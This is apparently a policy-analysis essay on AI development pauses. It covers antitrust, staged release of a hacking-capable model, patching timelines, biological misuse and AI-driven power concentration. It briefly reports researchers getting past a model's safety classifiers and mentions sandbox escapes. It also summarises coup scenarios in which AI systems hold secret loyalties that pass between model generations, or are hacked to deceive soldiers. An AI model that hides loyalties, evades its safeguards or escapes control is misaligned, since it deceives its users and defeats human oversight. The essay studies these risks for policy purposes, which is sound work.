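A company can wait on its own for as long as it stays ahead of its rivals. Bostrom finds such a pause relatively attractive because it requires no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that the leading companies are only a few months apart. In the example where the first three months of waiting reduce the risk from 20% to 10%, a company with a three-month lead could achieve that reduction alone. Reducing the risk to 5% takes another year, so its rivals would have to wait as well.

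On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for AI companies to cooperate on slowing development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Amodei thought the companies would need the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that they could start work without waiting for an exemption.

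Six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, which would violate section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrain competition. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that they want an injunction and triple damages. Their evidence is almost entirely public statements, and they do not claim the safety concerns are fake. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating.

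*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself. But in July, senior employees of several AI companies had signed a statement describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Companies may therefore be free to wait alone, which is commercially hardest, but face lawsuits if they agree to wait together.

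The suit is only a few months old, and general support for a slower pace is weaker evidence of an illegal agreement than a shared timetable would be. The suit concerns development, but a joint decision to withhold finished models could be at least as easy to challenge, because customers could point to a specific product they couldn't buy.

Lawyers disagree about whether the companies need an antitrust exemption to cooperate. Schnabel and Crane's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) supports a bill to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing law already leaves companies more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's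 *AI & Antitrust* (2026) includes a debate over whether existing law already covers such cooperation or regulators need to give clearer guidance.

The companies are unlikely to get a broad antitrust exemption soon. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted their sincerity in asking for both regulation and protection from antitrust law (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration later dismissed their efforts as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

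Suspicion of an agreement to slow down is reasonable, because the agreement could save the largest companies money and protect their position. A narrow agreement to share test results, or to hold back any model that fails a particular test, would be easier to defend than a common release date. It would also be closer to Bostrom's best policy, in which the length of the wait depends on test results.

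A government could avoid much of the antitrust problem by ordering all companies to wait, because the companies would be obeying the law instead of making a private agreement. But Bostrom warns that a government moratorium is more likely than a single company's pause to last too long, especially if it comes from a broad political movement against AI.

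## Does slow release protect the public from misuse or leave defenders behind?

Delaying the release of a new AI model gives people time to fix software that it could attack, or to prepare for a disease outbreak that it could help someone cause. But the people doing that work may need the model themselves. In 2026, Anthropic tried to address this problem by giving its best model for finding software flaws to defenders first. Large software companies made good use of the early access, but volunteer programmers and small public bodies got much less from it. A delay of a few months is also too short for most preparations against a biological attack.

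### Why attackers can start sooner

A criminal can start using a new model on the day they get access. A hospital first has to find the money, check that the model can legally process patient data, connect it to old systems and train staff. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan expect slow adoption to protect many jobs but accept that it does not hold attackers back.

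Suppose criminals need two weeks to put a new model to use and a hospital needs a year. The hospital is then at a disadvantage for 50 weeks. If insurance problems delay its purchase by six months, the disadvantage lasts 76 weeks. If the developer instead delays release to everyone by six months, both sides start later and the disadvantage is still 50 weeks, unless the hospital uses the extra time to prepare. But if the developer gives the hospital access six months before the public, the disadvantage shrinks to 24 weeks.

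A stall in adoption therefore hurts defenders more than attackers, while a stall in access slows both. Only giving defenders early access directly narrows the gap between them and attackers.

Defenders have some advantages. A software company can read its own source code and test it before release, and one fix protects every customer who installs it. But many organisations lack the staff to benefit. A commentary in Fortune (2026) points out that underfunded state and local agencies run some of America's water systems and power distribution. The security leaders Otto (2026) interviewed for *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* expected attackers to have the advantage for about two years.

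Google confirmed that criminals have already used an AI model to find and exploit a previously unknown flaw, which let them bypass two-factor login. The newsletter Resilient Cyber calls it the first documented case of its kind.

### A model for defenders only

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, six weeks after its staff started using it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes some of the software flaws the model found. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it.

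Anthropic withheld the model from the public because it had no safeguards that could reliably stop customers from using the model for attacks. Instead, it gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It also offered them up to $100 million of free use.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 partner organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicts that many other AI companies will have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the best defensive tools. By that estimate, the first 200 partners were at most 0.2% of those who needed help. They were still a good choice, because many of them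 make software that the others use.

### The public launch and the export controls

Anthropic released a public version, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a model. Fable has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave to Glasswing partners the same day, but smaller AI systems called classifiers check Fable's conversations for requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation. When they detect one, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic says this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

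Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The administration feared that hostile groups could do the same, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

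Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow problem, and that the same standard would stop nearly every new model in the industry. Anthropic then tested other models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all of them could write the same code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so outsiders can check it.

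On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, after 19 days offline. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised to let the government test future models before release.

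The controls probably prevented very little misuse. Attackers could still use the weaker models that did the same thing, while security teams lost Mythos 5. But officials could not be sure on the first day that the problem was narrow. If someone had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, a quick shutdown would have been much more valuable. The UK's AI Security Institute had already made some progress towards one in a short test.

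*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI has since released more capable models to the public.

Anthropic still gives only approved users the versions with fewer safeguards. On 6 October, it introduced three levels of access that security teams can apply for, and moved Glasswing members into one of them. The arrangement covers both existing and new models, including the latest, Mythos 5.2, released on 10 November. In *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, Kovacs (2026) describes the model as better at finding flaws.

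### How much time a restriction buys

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, proposed the term "adaptation buffer" in 2025 for the time between when a dangerous AI capability first appears and when it becomes widely available. She argued that because each capability gets cheaper to reproduce, governments can't stop it from spreading and should use the buffer to prepare.

The lag between closed and open-weight models is a good way to estimate the buffer's length, because users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models. Epoch AI found that in 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones on its index of general capability. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 20 April and scored slightly lower than Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released five months earlier.

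These figures come from the first half of the year, and the lag in hacking ability may be longer or shorter than the average. If defenders get the model early, their buffer starts before public release. Fable came out two months after Glasswing began, so if an open-weight model matched Fable four months after its release, Glasswing's first partners would have a six-month head start. Anthropic's prediction implies that rivals would catch up between December 2026 and June 2027, 8 to 14 months after Glasswing began.

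### What fits into four months

To repair a software flaw, someone has to confirm that it is real and report it, the software's maintainers have to write a fix (a patch), and users have to install it. By convention, researchers publish the details 90 days after finding the flaw, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner.

The table shows the timeline for one flaw during a four-month head start. The fast case uses Anthropic's average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw. The publication dates follow the convention, and the other intervals are illustrative. In the slow case, the maintainers need the full 90 days and a hospital installs updates once a quarter.

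| Step | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| AI finds the flaw | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Reviewers report it to the maintainers | Day 14 | Day 30 |
| Maintainers release a patch | Day 28 | Day 90 |
| User installs the patch | Day 35 | Day 180 |
| Researchers publish the details | Day 73 | Day 90 |
| A similar open-weight model appears | Day 120 | Day 120 |

In the fast case, the user is safe almost three months before the open-weight model appears. In the slow case, the hospital isn't safe until two months after the model appears. It is also exposed for 90 days after the flaw's details become public, when attackers no longer need AI to find it.

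Waiting 90 days to patch has become more dangerous. Of the flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, half were attacked within 120 days of publication. In the first half of 2026, half were attacked within 80 days, according to figures in *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A hospital that patches every 90 days would usually have patched in time in 2025 but not in 2026. If someone publishes working attack code, even a week can be too long. The security company Aviatrix, summarising data from 10,000 organisations, reports that 63% of critical flaws were still unpatched after seven days.

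### What defenders have fixed

Large organisations have fixed many flaws. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version using a weaker model. Hendrix and Faler's *Bugmageddon?* (2026) reports that in July, Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in one monthly update and Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to patch bugs that Mythos had found.

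Open-source software has been much slower to improve. Anyone can copy and use it, and volunteers maintain much of it. By May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

Glasswing's public records listed 37,966 findings in early November, but most were candidates that nobody had checked. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), outside reviewers had examined 6,376 and confirmed 94% of them. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers, and about 4% of those had a recorded fix. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) criticised the project for having only 217 fixes for 37,966 findings, which is an unfair comparison because it includes the unchecked candidates.

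That is still a poor result. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a later count of 629 confirmed patches for the 5,087 flaws, which were in 680 projects. That is about 19 patches a week since April. At that rate, maintainers would complete about 320 in four months and need more than four years to finish the rest.

The true rate is probably higher, because Anthropic reported more than half of the flaws after early September and some maintainers release fixes without announcing them. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the records also omit repairs that companies such as Microsoft make to their own products. But VulnCheck is right that finding flaws is no longer the hard part. It also reports that Anthropic's scanning tool leaves some of the checking to maintainers. Curl's maintainers, who run a widely used program for transferring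 data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

Companies that own their code can patch it much faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used a public model, Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. At that rate, they could fix about 12,000 in four months. Much of the repair work therefore doesn't require the strongest model, and a company that hasn't adopted any AI tool may gain more from starting now than from waiting for Mythos.

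In August, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). The fund would provide about $7,900 for each of the 4,458 flaws without a confirmed patch, roughly two weeks' pay for an engineer who earns $200,000 a year. So money may be less of an obstacle than finding people who know the code well enough to change it safely.

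### Are attackers pulling ahead?

Researchers and companies disclosed more than 100,000 software flaws between January and mid-November 2026, over twice as many as in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to AI, but the official records don't show how each flaw was found, so nobody can measure AI's share.

It is also unclear how much this adds to the danger. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that attackers still exploit about 1.4% of published flaws. If the total has doubled and that share hasn't changed, attackers are exploiting about twice as many. But Lichtenberg cites a separate analysis that found the number of flaws needing urgent repair had hardly grown. Many of the additional flaws may be minor, or attackers may not have exploited them yet.

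Glasswing hasn't found everything. In November, the security company Calif used a new OpenAI model to find a critical flaw in Java, a programming language that about 90% of Fortune 500 companies use. Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Breaking the Entire Structure of Software That Powers the World*, reports that one researcher needed an hour to find the flaw and two more hours to work out an attack, and that the work cost less than $200. Calif was on the defenders' side, but a criminal with a similar model could have done the same.

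Rushed repairs can cause damage too. Over six days in November, failures hit Microsoft 365, American air traffic, two large banks and a National Security Agency network. Lichtenberg notes that most of them happened while someone was changing or fixing something, and that no company or agency called them attacks. Some commentators blamed hurried patching. That is plausible for Microsoft, which traced its outage to a faulty July update, but not for air traffic, where the government blamed a contractor replacing copper wiring. Hospitals have good reason to test a patch before installing it, so telling them to hurry is only a partial solution.

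Defenders may do better in the long run. They have to remove each old flaw only once, and they can use AI to check new code before anyone runs it. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said in November that he saw signs that the flood of patches had peaked. The greatest danger comes during the transition, when attackers can find old flaws easily and many organisations haven't installed the fixes.

### Why biological weapons are different

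An attacker who has found a software flaw can use it within hours, but a group that gets instructions for a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill. Kapoor and Narayanan see these requirements as opportunities to stop an attack. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers, and governments can track dangerous materials.

Defence is slower too. Microsoft can patch millions of computers overnight, but nobody can immunise millions of people that quickly. Covid vaccines were developed faster than any before them, yet Britain authorised its first one almost eleven months after the virus's genome was published. Four months might be enough for DNA companies to improve their screening, but not to develop and distribute a new vaccine. Mistakes are also harder to undo. A bank can restore its records from a backup, but a contagious virus can keep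 spreading after its makers want it to stop.

Restricting AI access makes more sense for biology than for hacking. Defenders need powerful AI to find software flaws before attackers do, but they can screen DNA orders and stockpile protective equipment without it. But the restrictions also slow medical research. Fable's safeguards sent most questions about biology and chemistry to a weaker model, because the same knowledge can serve both medicine and weapons.

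Anthropic tested how well Mythos 5 could predict the effect of genetic changes on the assembly of a virus's outer shell, using a type of harmless virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. The model did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained it for the task. This ability could help researchers design treatments, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic planned to give a small number of biologists access without the biology safeguards, much as it had done for security teams.

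Defenders need a longer buffer against biological misuse than against hacking, and companies cannot easily provide one. If an open-weight model matches Fable in four months, anyone can download that model, and the restrictions on Fable no longer protect the public.

### Restrict access or build resilience?

If restrictions are only temporary, the outcome depends largely on what people do while they last. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues proposed reducing the harm an AI capability causes at a given level of spread, instead of relying on limits to its spread. Society can avoid harmful uses, defend against them, and remedy the damage afterwards. For a power company facing cyberattacks, this might mean prosecuting hackers, patching its control software and keeping equipment that staff can operate by hand.

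Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar case for resilience. They argue that it works wherever an attack comes from, including a foreign open-weight model, whereas restrictions on AI companies depend on a single barrier. If that barrier fails and nobody has prepared, the damage will be worse.

They wrote their essay in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them that AI is changing the job market slowly but disagrees about its dangers. Thompson points out that AI models can develop abilities their makers did not expect. He thinks this makes AI abnormal and justifies "extraordinary regulations" that stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

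Kapoor and Narayanan call a government intervention extraordinary if it responds to predicted rather than demonstrated harm, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs. The June order against Anthropic had all three. It also illustrates their concern about such measures, since it shut out hundreds of millions of people over a capability that weaker models also had.

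They also argue that society has coped with superhuman hacking tools before. For years, anyone could download automated programs that found flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders used them too, and software became safer. This precedent is useful, but Mythos is a bigger change than those programs were. It found the FFmpeg flaw that they had missed five million times, and it can also write the attack. Thompson's point about unexpected abilities has some support as well. Anthropic attributes Mythos's hacking skill to its general ability to write code and reason, and the model succeeded with virus shells without specific training.

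Thompson's position is weaker on what a government could do. To keep a capability scarce for years, a government would have to restrict open-weight models as well as companies' own products. The United States cannot do this alone, because some of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Kapoor and Narayanan complain that Thompson does not say how far he would go.

They admit that their own proposal has a practical problem. Resilience requires legislatures, agencies, companies and local authorities to work together, and the US government is not good at organising this. It has made a start with an executive order of 2 June, which set up a clearinghouse for agencies to share information about software flaws. But sharing information doesn't get patches installed at a small water company with no security staff.

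The two approaches are compatible over short periods. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release could help by giving defenders more time, and they call Project Glasswing important but insufficient. The results so far support them, because early access helped organisations that already had engineers. A longer delay would do little for those without them unless someone also paid for people to repair and update their systems.

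## Does a stall concentrate power in a few hands?

The limited releases of 2026 gave a few hundred organisations a tool that everyone else had to wait for. If access to transformative AI stayed that narrow for years, the people who had it might gain enough power to ignore courts, voters and rivals. This danger is greatest when a company or government withholds the AI from others but keeps using it. If deployment stalls because customers turn the AI down, the stall is more likely to limit the owner's power, because the owner earns less and fewer institutions depend on the AI.

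### Ownership, access and gains

Calling AI concentrated might mean that a few companies own the best models, that few people can use them, or that few people benefit. These don't always go together. A few companies own the frontier models of 2026, but more than a billion people use AI of some kind, and a programmer who saves ten hours a week with it benefits without owning any of it.

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, make a similar division and add hardware. Nvidia accounted for 83% of the value of AI chips sold in the first quarter of 2026, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Stead and Hobbs reserve "extreme" for cases in which a small group severely disempowers most people and nobody can contest or reverse it, so a company that merely becomes very rich doesn't qualify.

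| Version of the stall | Ownership of frontier models | Access to them | Gains from using them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer withholds the model | Little change at first | Narrows to staff and chosen partners | Go to the developer and its partners |
| Law or liability blocks release | May favour companies that can afford to wait | Narrows in the same way, and officials may choose the exceptions | Go to whoever has permission |
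| The model costs too much to run | Favours companies with the most chips | Narrows to customers who can pay | Go to large companies with valuable uses |
| Users refuse it | May shift to companies with other income | Stays open to anyone who signs up | Small, and go to the few who adopt it |

A stall does not immediately change which companies own the models. Over several years, however, falling sales could ruin companies that sell only AI and leave frontier development to governments or to companies with other income, such as Alphabet.

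### Replacing the people a ruler needs

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, explains how narrow access to AI could turn into political power. It begins with the fact that even dictators need soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and workers to keep the economy running, and any of them can refuse. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely have them, because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to do the same.

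Advanced AI could remove this check by doing the work of the people who might refuse. In *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. A leader who could run a project of that size with AI wouldn't have to persuade anyone that it was a good idea.

The AI might be openly loyal to its leader. Forethought imagines an army that rushes to buy robot soldiers during a crisis. The robots' developers have trained them to obey both the law and the head of state but haven't taught them which to put first, so they sometimes carry out illegal orders.

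The loyalty might also be secret. A chief executive who had replaced the company's engineers with obedient AI could tell it to build models that appeared to serve their users but really served the executive. Those models would pass the loyalty on to their successors, and eventually the company might sell one to the army. An accidental flaw could spread from one model to the next in the same way, but the executive would be spreading this loyalty deliberately.

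Loyal AI is much less useful to a plotter if everyone else has equally good AI. Opponents could use theirs to look for hidden loyalties, protect their computers and plan a response. Forethought therefore treats exclusive access as a danger in itself. A few people with millions of copies of an expert system could hack, plan and campaign far better than anyone trying to stop them, and might hide how capable the system was.

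Access to the best models can become exclusive within a company as well as between companies. Many employees now need these models to do their jobs. If AI took over the research, only a few executives might still have access, leaving fewer people to notice or report a plot.

The argument depends on AI outperforming top human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and some of the coup scenarios also require robots that can fully replace soldiers. Forethought acknowledges that AI in 2025 fell far short of these capabilities. The argument does not require one company to be far ahead, although that would increase the risk. It also does not require developers to be able to control AI reliably, since a plotter might seize power with a system that seemed loyal and then lose power to it.

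### What a stall would prevent

Much of the risk that AI concentrates power depends on deployment. Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI. A leader could exploit a flawed chain of command, a developer could build secret loyalties into the AI, an attacker could hack the army's systems, or someone could quickly build a new force in secret. Only the secret build-up would work if the army had not already deployed AI.

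A secret build-up also seems hard during a stall. In Forethought's illustration, a company raises trillions of dollars, builds factories and robots on a huge scale, and then orders the robots to make drones when the government tries to break it up. A company with hardly any customers would struggle to raise that much money.

Other uses of exclusive access don't require robots or factories. A head of state could use AI to run better election campaigns, find legal loopholes and choose which opponents to prosecute. In Forethought's example of a coup by these methods, a government first takes over all frontier AI development. The head of state then gets personal access to the resulting system, which ordinary citizens might never use.

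A long stall could also make a coup easier after it ended. If a company planted secret loyalties in its model while nobody outside the company had comparable AI, auditors would have little chance of finding them. The loyalties would do no harm until the army and civil service adopted the model, perhaps all at once because they had waited so long.

Faster research would also give a company's staff a bigger lead over the public. Suppose a company keeps each model to itself for six months. If AI doubles the pace of progress, that delay gives its staff a lead equal to a year of progress at the old pace. At ten times the old pace, the lead equals five years.

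### Forethought's safeguards

Forethought proposes rules for AI, technical measures to enforce them, and ways to give more people a say. Developers would train AI to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties into AI systems. An army would buy from several suppliers that used different companies' AI, and no single person would control enough military systems to stage a coup. Auditors looking for secret loyalties would have access to the training data as well as the finished model. Security inside AI companies would have to withstand even the chief executive, who may be able to demand exceptions nobody else could get.

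Forethought also wants developers to share AI capabilities, though not all in the same way.

| What the AI is good at | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Weapons research | Few people, under the supervision of several government bodies |
| Hacking | People who protect critical systems first, and others later |
| AI research | The developer's employees and outside auditors |
| Strategy and planning | The public if possible, and otherwise employees, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |

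These recommendations are compatible with a limited release. Anthropic gave a hacking model to defenders first, which is close to what Forethought suggests. The recommendations are much harder to reconcile with keeping a model entirely in-house, because then only one organisation has access and nobody can check it.

Forethought admits that a determined leader could remove many of the safeguards. It answers that some, such as the terms of a contract between a company and a government, can be changed only if both sides agree. It also expects many would-be plotters to be opportunists, who would not look for a way to seize power but might take one if they came across it. That is plausible, but it is a guess about motives, and a stall could create such an opportunity by leaving an executive with the only copy of a very capable system.

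### Do burdensome rules favour large companies?

Rules can also concentrate power by driving small companies out of business. If approval costs $15 million, a company with annual sales of $1.5 billion spends 1% of its sales on it, while one with sales of $30 million spends half. Large companies can also employ full-time specialists to deal with regulators.

Genetically modified (GM) crops are a good test, because governments require companies to get each one approved. According to the OECD's *Structural changes in the seed industry*, approval takes nearly seven years on average in the United States and about five in the European Union, though the two figures aren't directly comparable. *A Meta-Analysis of GM Crops Regulatory Approval Costs* (Phillips and Williams, 2023) collected more than 70 cost estimates from 16 countries. The lowest was $73,000 for one trait in one market. The highest,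 from a study the industry commissioned, was $35 million for approval to grow a crop in two countries and import it into five markets.

The estimates differ partly because some researchers count only direct spending on approval, while others include earlier tests that a company might have run anyway. Phillips and Williams conclude that the cost of delay has the largest effect on the long-term returns from a new technology, although farmers and consumers bear most of that cost.

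Approval costs can also keep a technology out of small markets. Phillips and Williams suppose that a company earns $10 for each hectare planted with its seed. The company would then have to sell seed for 50,000 hectares to recover even a $500,000 approval cost. They count at least 40 maize-growing countries where a company probably couldn't recover the cost within ten years. In many of these countries, companies haven't applied for approval even though the crop isn't banned.

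The seed industry has become very concentrated. In 2018–20, Bayer and Corteva supplied the seed for 72% of US corn acres and 66% of US soybean acres, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Expanded Intellectual Property Protections for Crop Seeds Increase Innovation and Market Power*. An earlier article from the same agency, *Rising Concentration in Agricultural Input Industries Influences New Farm Technologies*, reported that companies merged partly to share the fixed costs of getting approval.

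But approval costs were probably not the main cause. When researchers interviewed executives at nine seed companies, most named the rising cost of plant-breeding research as a key reason for mergers. Even executives at vegetable seed companies, where GM technology wasn't relevant at the time, gave this answer. The executives also considered regulation, patents and the cost of GM technology relevant.

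The OECD points out that the market for GM seed had grown strongly, which should have allowed more companies to afford approval. It concludes that regulation may keep the industry more concentrated than it would otherwise be, but does not explain why concentration kept rising. Heisey and Schimmelpfennig (2006), in *Regulation and the Structure of Biotechnology Industries*, also thought other costs and revenues were more likely to explain the mergers until then.

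Anderson and Sheldon (2024), in *R&D Concentration in Soybean and Cotton Markets*, found evidence that companies spent more on research to improve their products as the market for GM cotton and soybeans grew. Growth in a market like that doesn't necessarily make room for new companies, because the cost of keeping up grows too.

### What happened after Europe's data protection law

The EU began enforcing the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on 25 May 2018, so researchers knew exactly when the rules changed. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the outside companies that websites use for services such as advertising and counting visitors. They repeatedly visited more than 27,000 leading websites during 2018, appearing to be a user in France, and recorded which of these companies each site contacted.

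One week after enforcement began, the average site used 15% fewer of these suppliers. About three quarters of the drop happened within days of the deadline. Johnson and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every company's market share in percent. Ten companies with 10% each give an index of 1,000, and a monopoly gives 10,000. The index rose 17% across all suppliers, from 146 to 171, and 25% for advertising.

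Google benefited most clearly. Among sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's and then dropped one, 98.9% kept Google's. The sites may have thought large suppliers offered better products or were legally safer. So a rule can favour large companies even if small ones can afford to comply, because customers worried about the law may choose a familiar name.

The effect had mostly faded by the end of 2018. The number of suppliers and overall concentration were back where they had started, although advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated. The reason is hard to tell because websites had been adding suppliers before the law, and there was no clean comparison group of unaffected sites. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have learned that they could ignore parts of the law. Stricter enforcement might have had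 a more lasting effect.

Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, compared EU companies with similar American ones and estimated that the law effectively raised the cost of data by 22%. Because data is a small part of most companies' costs, their total costs rose by only 0.1–0.6%. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022) nevertheless reports that profits fell by 8% on average, and by almost twice as much at small technology companies.

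These results are more consistent than they look, because a small percentage rise in costs can cause a much larger percentage fall in profit when margins are thin. If a company has $100 in revenue and $95 in costs, a 0.4% rise in costs, or 38 cents, cuts its profit from $5 to $4.62, a fall of almost 8%.

The cost of building a frontier AI model is a much bigger barrier to entry than regulation. None of the main AI laws of 2026 requires approval before release, and the American state laws have lighter requirements for smaller companies. Even if a future approval process cost $100 million per model, that would be about 1% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure for future models in the first half of 2026. A start-up with $200 million would have to spend half its money on approval, but it couldn't afford to train a frontier model even without that expense.

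Rules could have more effect on companies that build products with AI. A small company selling diagnostic software has a far smaller budget than a frontier developer, so the cost of approval takes up a larger share of it, and a long wait could bankrupt the company. Hospitals might also prefer the largest supplier for the same reason that websites kept Google. A stall caused by regulation could leave a few companies in control of medical AI, even if the same rules applied to companies of every size.

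Large companies may also influence the rules. Heisey and Schimmelpfennig found that, roughly speaking, agricultural biotechnology companies with larger sales or research budgets spent more on lobbying and campaign contributions.

### How a stall could limit power

A company that can't sell its AI has less money to spend on chips, factories and political influence. Hadshar's account of extreme power concentration depends heavily on that money. She describes how AI could replace workers and send more of a country's income to the owners of capital. If most tax revenue then came from AI companies, governments would have less reason to look after their citizens. None of this can happen on a large scale while most employers are not using the AI, so workers can still strike and governments still need their taxes.

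Slow adoption also limits what the owner of a powerful AI can do in the physical world. The AI might design a better weapon in a day, but someone still has to obtain materials, run a factory and avoid inspectors' attention. Forethought replies that advanced AI could automate factories too, without human employees who might talk. That would be a serious danger, but it requires a lot of equipment, and during a stall there would be fewer robots to buy or take over.

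These limits offer less protection against an attack on computers or public opinion. A company with unmatched hacking ability could break into a government network without building anything, just as the agents that attacked Hugging Face needed no factory.

Competition can make exclusive access short-lived. The best open-weight models are only a few months behind, so if a company withholds a model, anyone may soon be able to download something similar. Hadshar also sees ways for competitors to catch up, for example if self-improving AI made rapid progress only briefly. But a few months could be enough for a coup, and the lag would matter more if research sped up. Open-weight models also distribute the software but not the chips, so someone who downloads a frontier model can run a few copies, while a large cloud company can run millions.

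Wide deployment can also concentrate power. Stead and Hobbs describe a developer that makes its AI available to almost everyone but keeps ownership and nearly all the economic benefit. Governments and industries that couldn't function without the system would find it hard to refuse the developer's demands.

Dependence on AI can also make a coup easier. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most of an army's personnel rely on the same AI adviser. Officers hack it to make it tell everyone at once that the coup has already succeeded and has broad support. The army has no robot soldiers, and the plot works only because so many people use and trust a single system. A stall would prevent this, but so would using several advisers from different companies.

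Power is therefore least concentrated when several competing suppliers deploy AI widely, and a stall makes that harder to achieve. However, a stall in adoption might well be safer than wide deployment by a single supplier.

### What 272 experts estimated

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to estimate the harm from 24 kinds of AI risk by 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they rated, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

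On average, the experts gave power centralisation an 18% chance (95% confidence interval: 12.1% to 24.8%) of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments took no new measures against AI risks. They gave higher probabilities only to dangerous AI capabilities and the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, cost-effective measures, the estimate for power centralisation fell to 11%. When the experts picked the three risks that worried them most, 23.5% included power centralisation.

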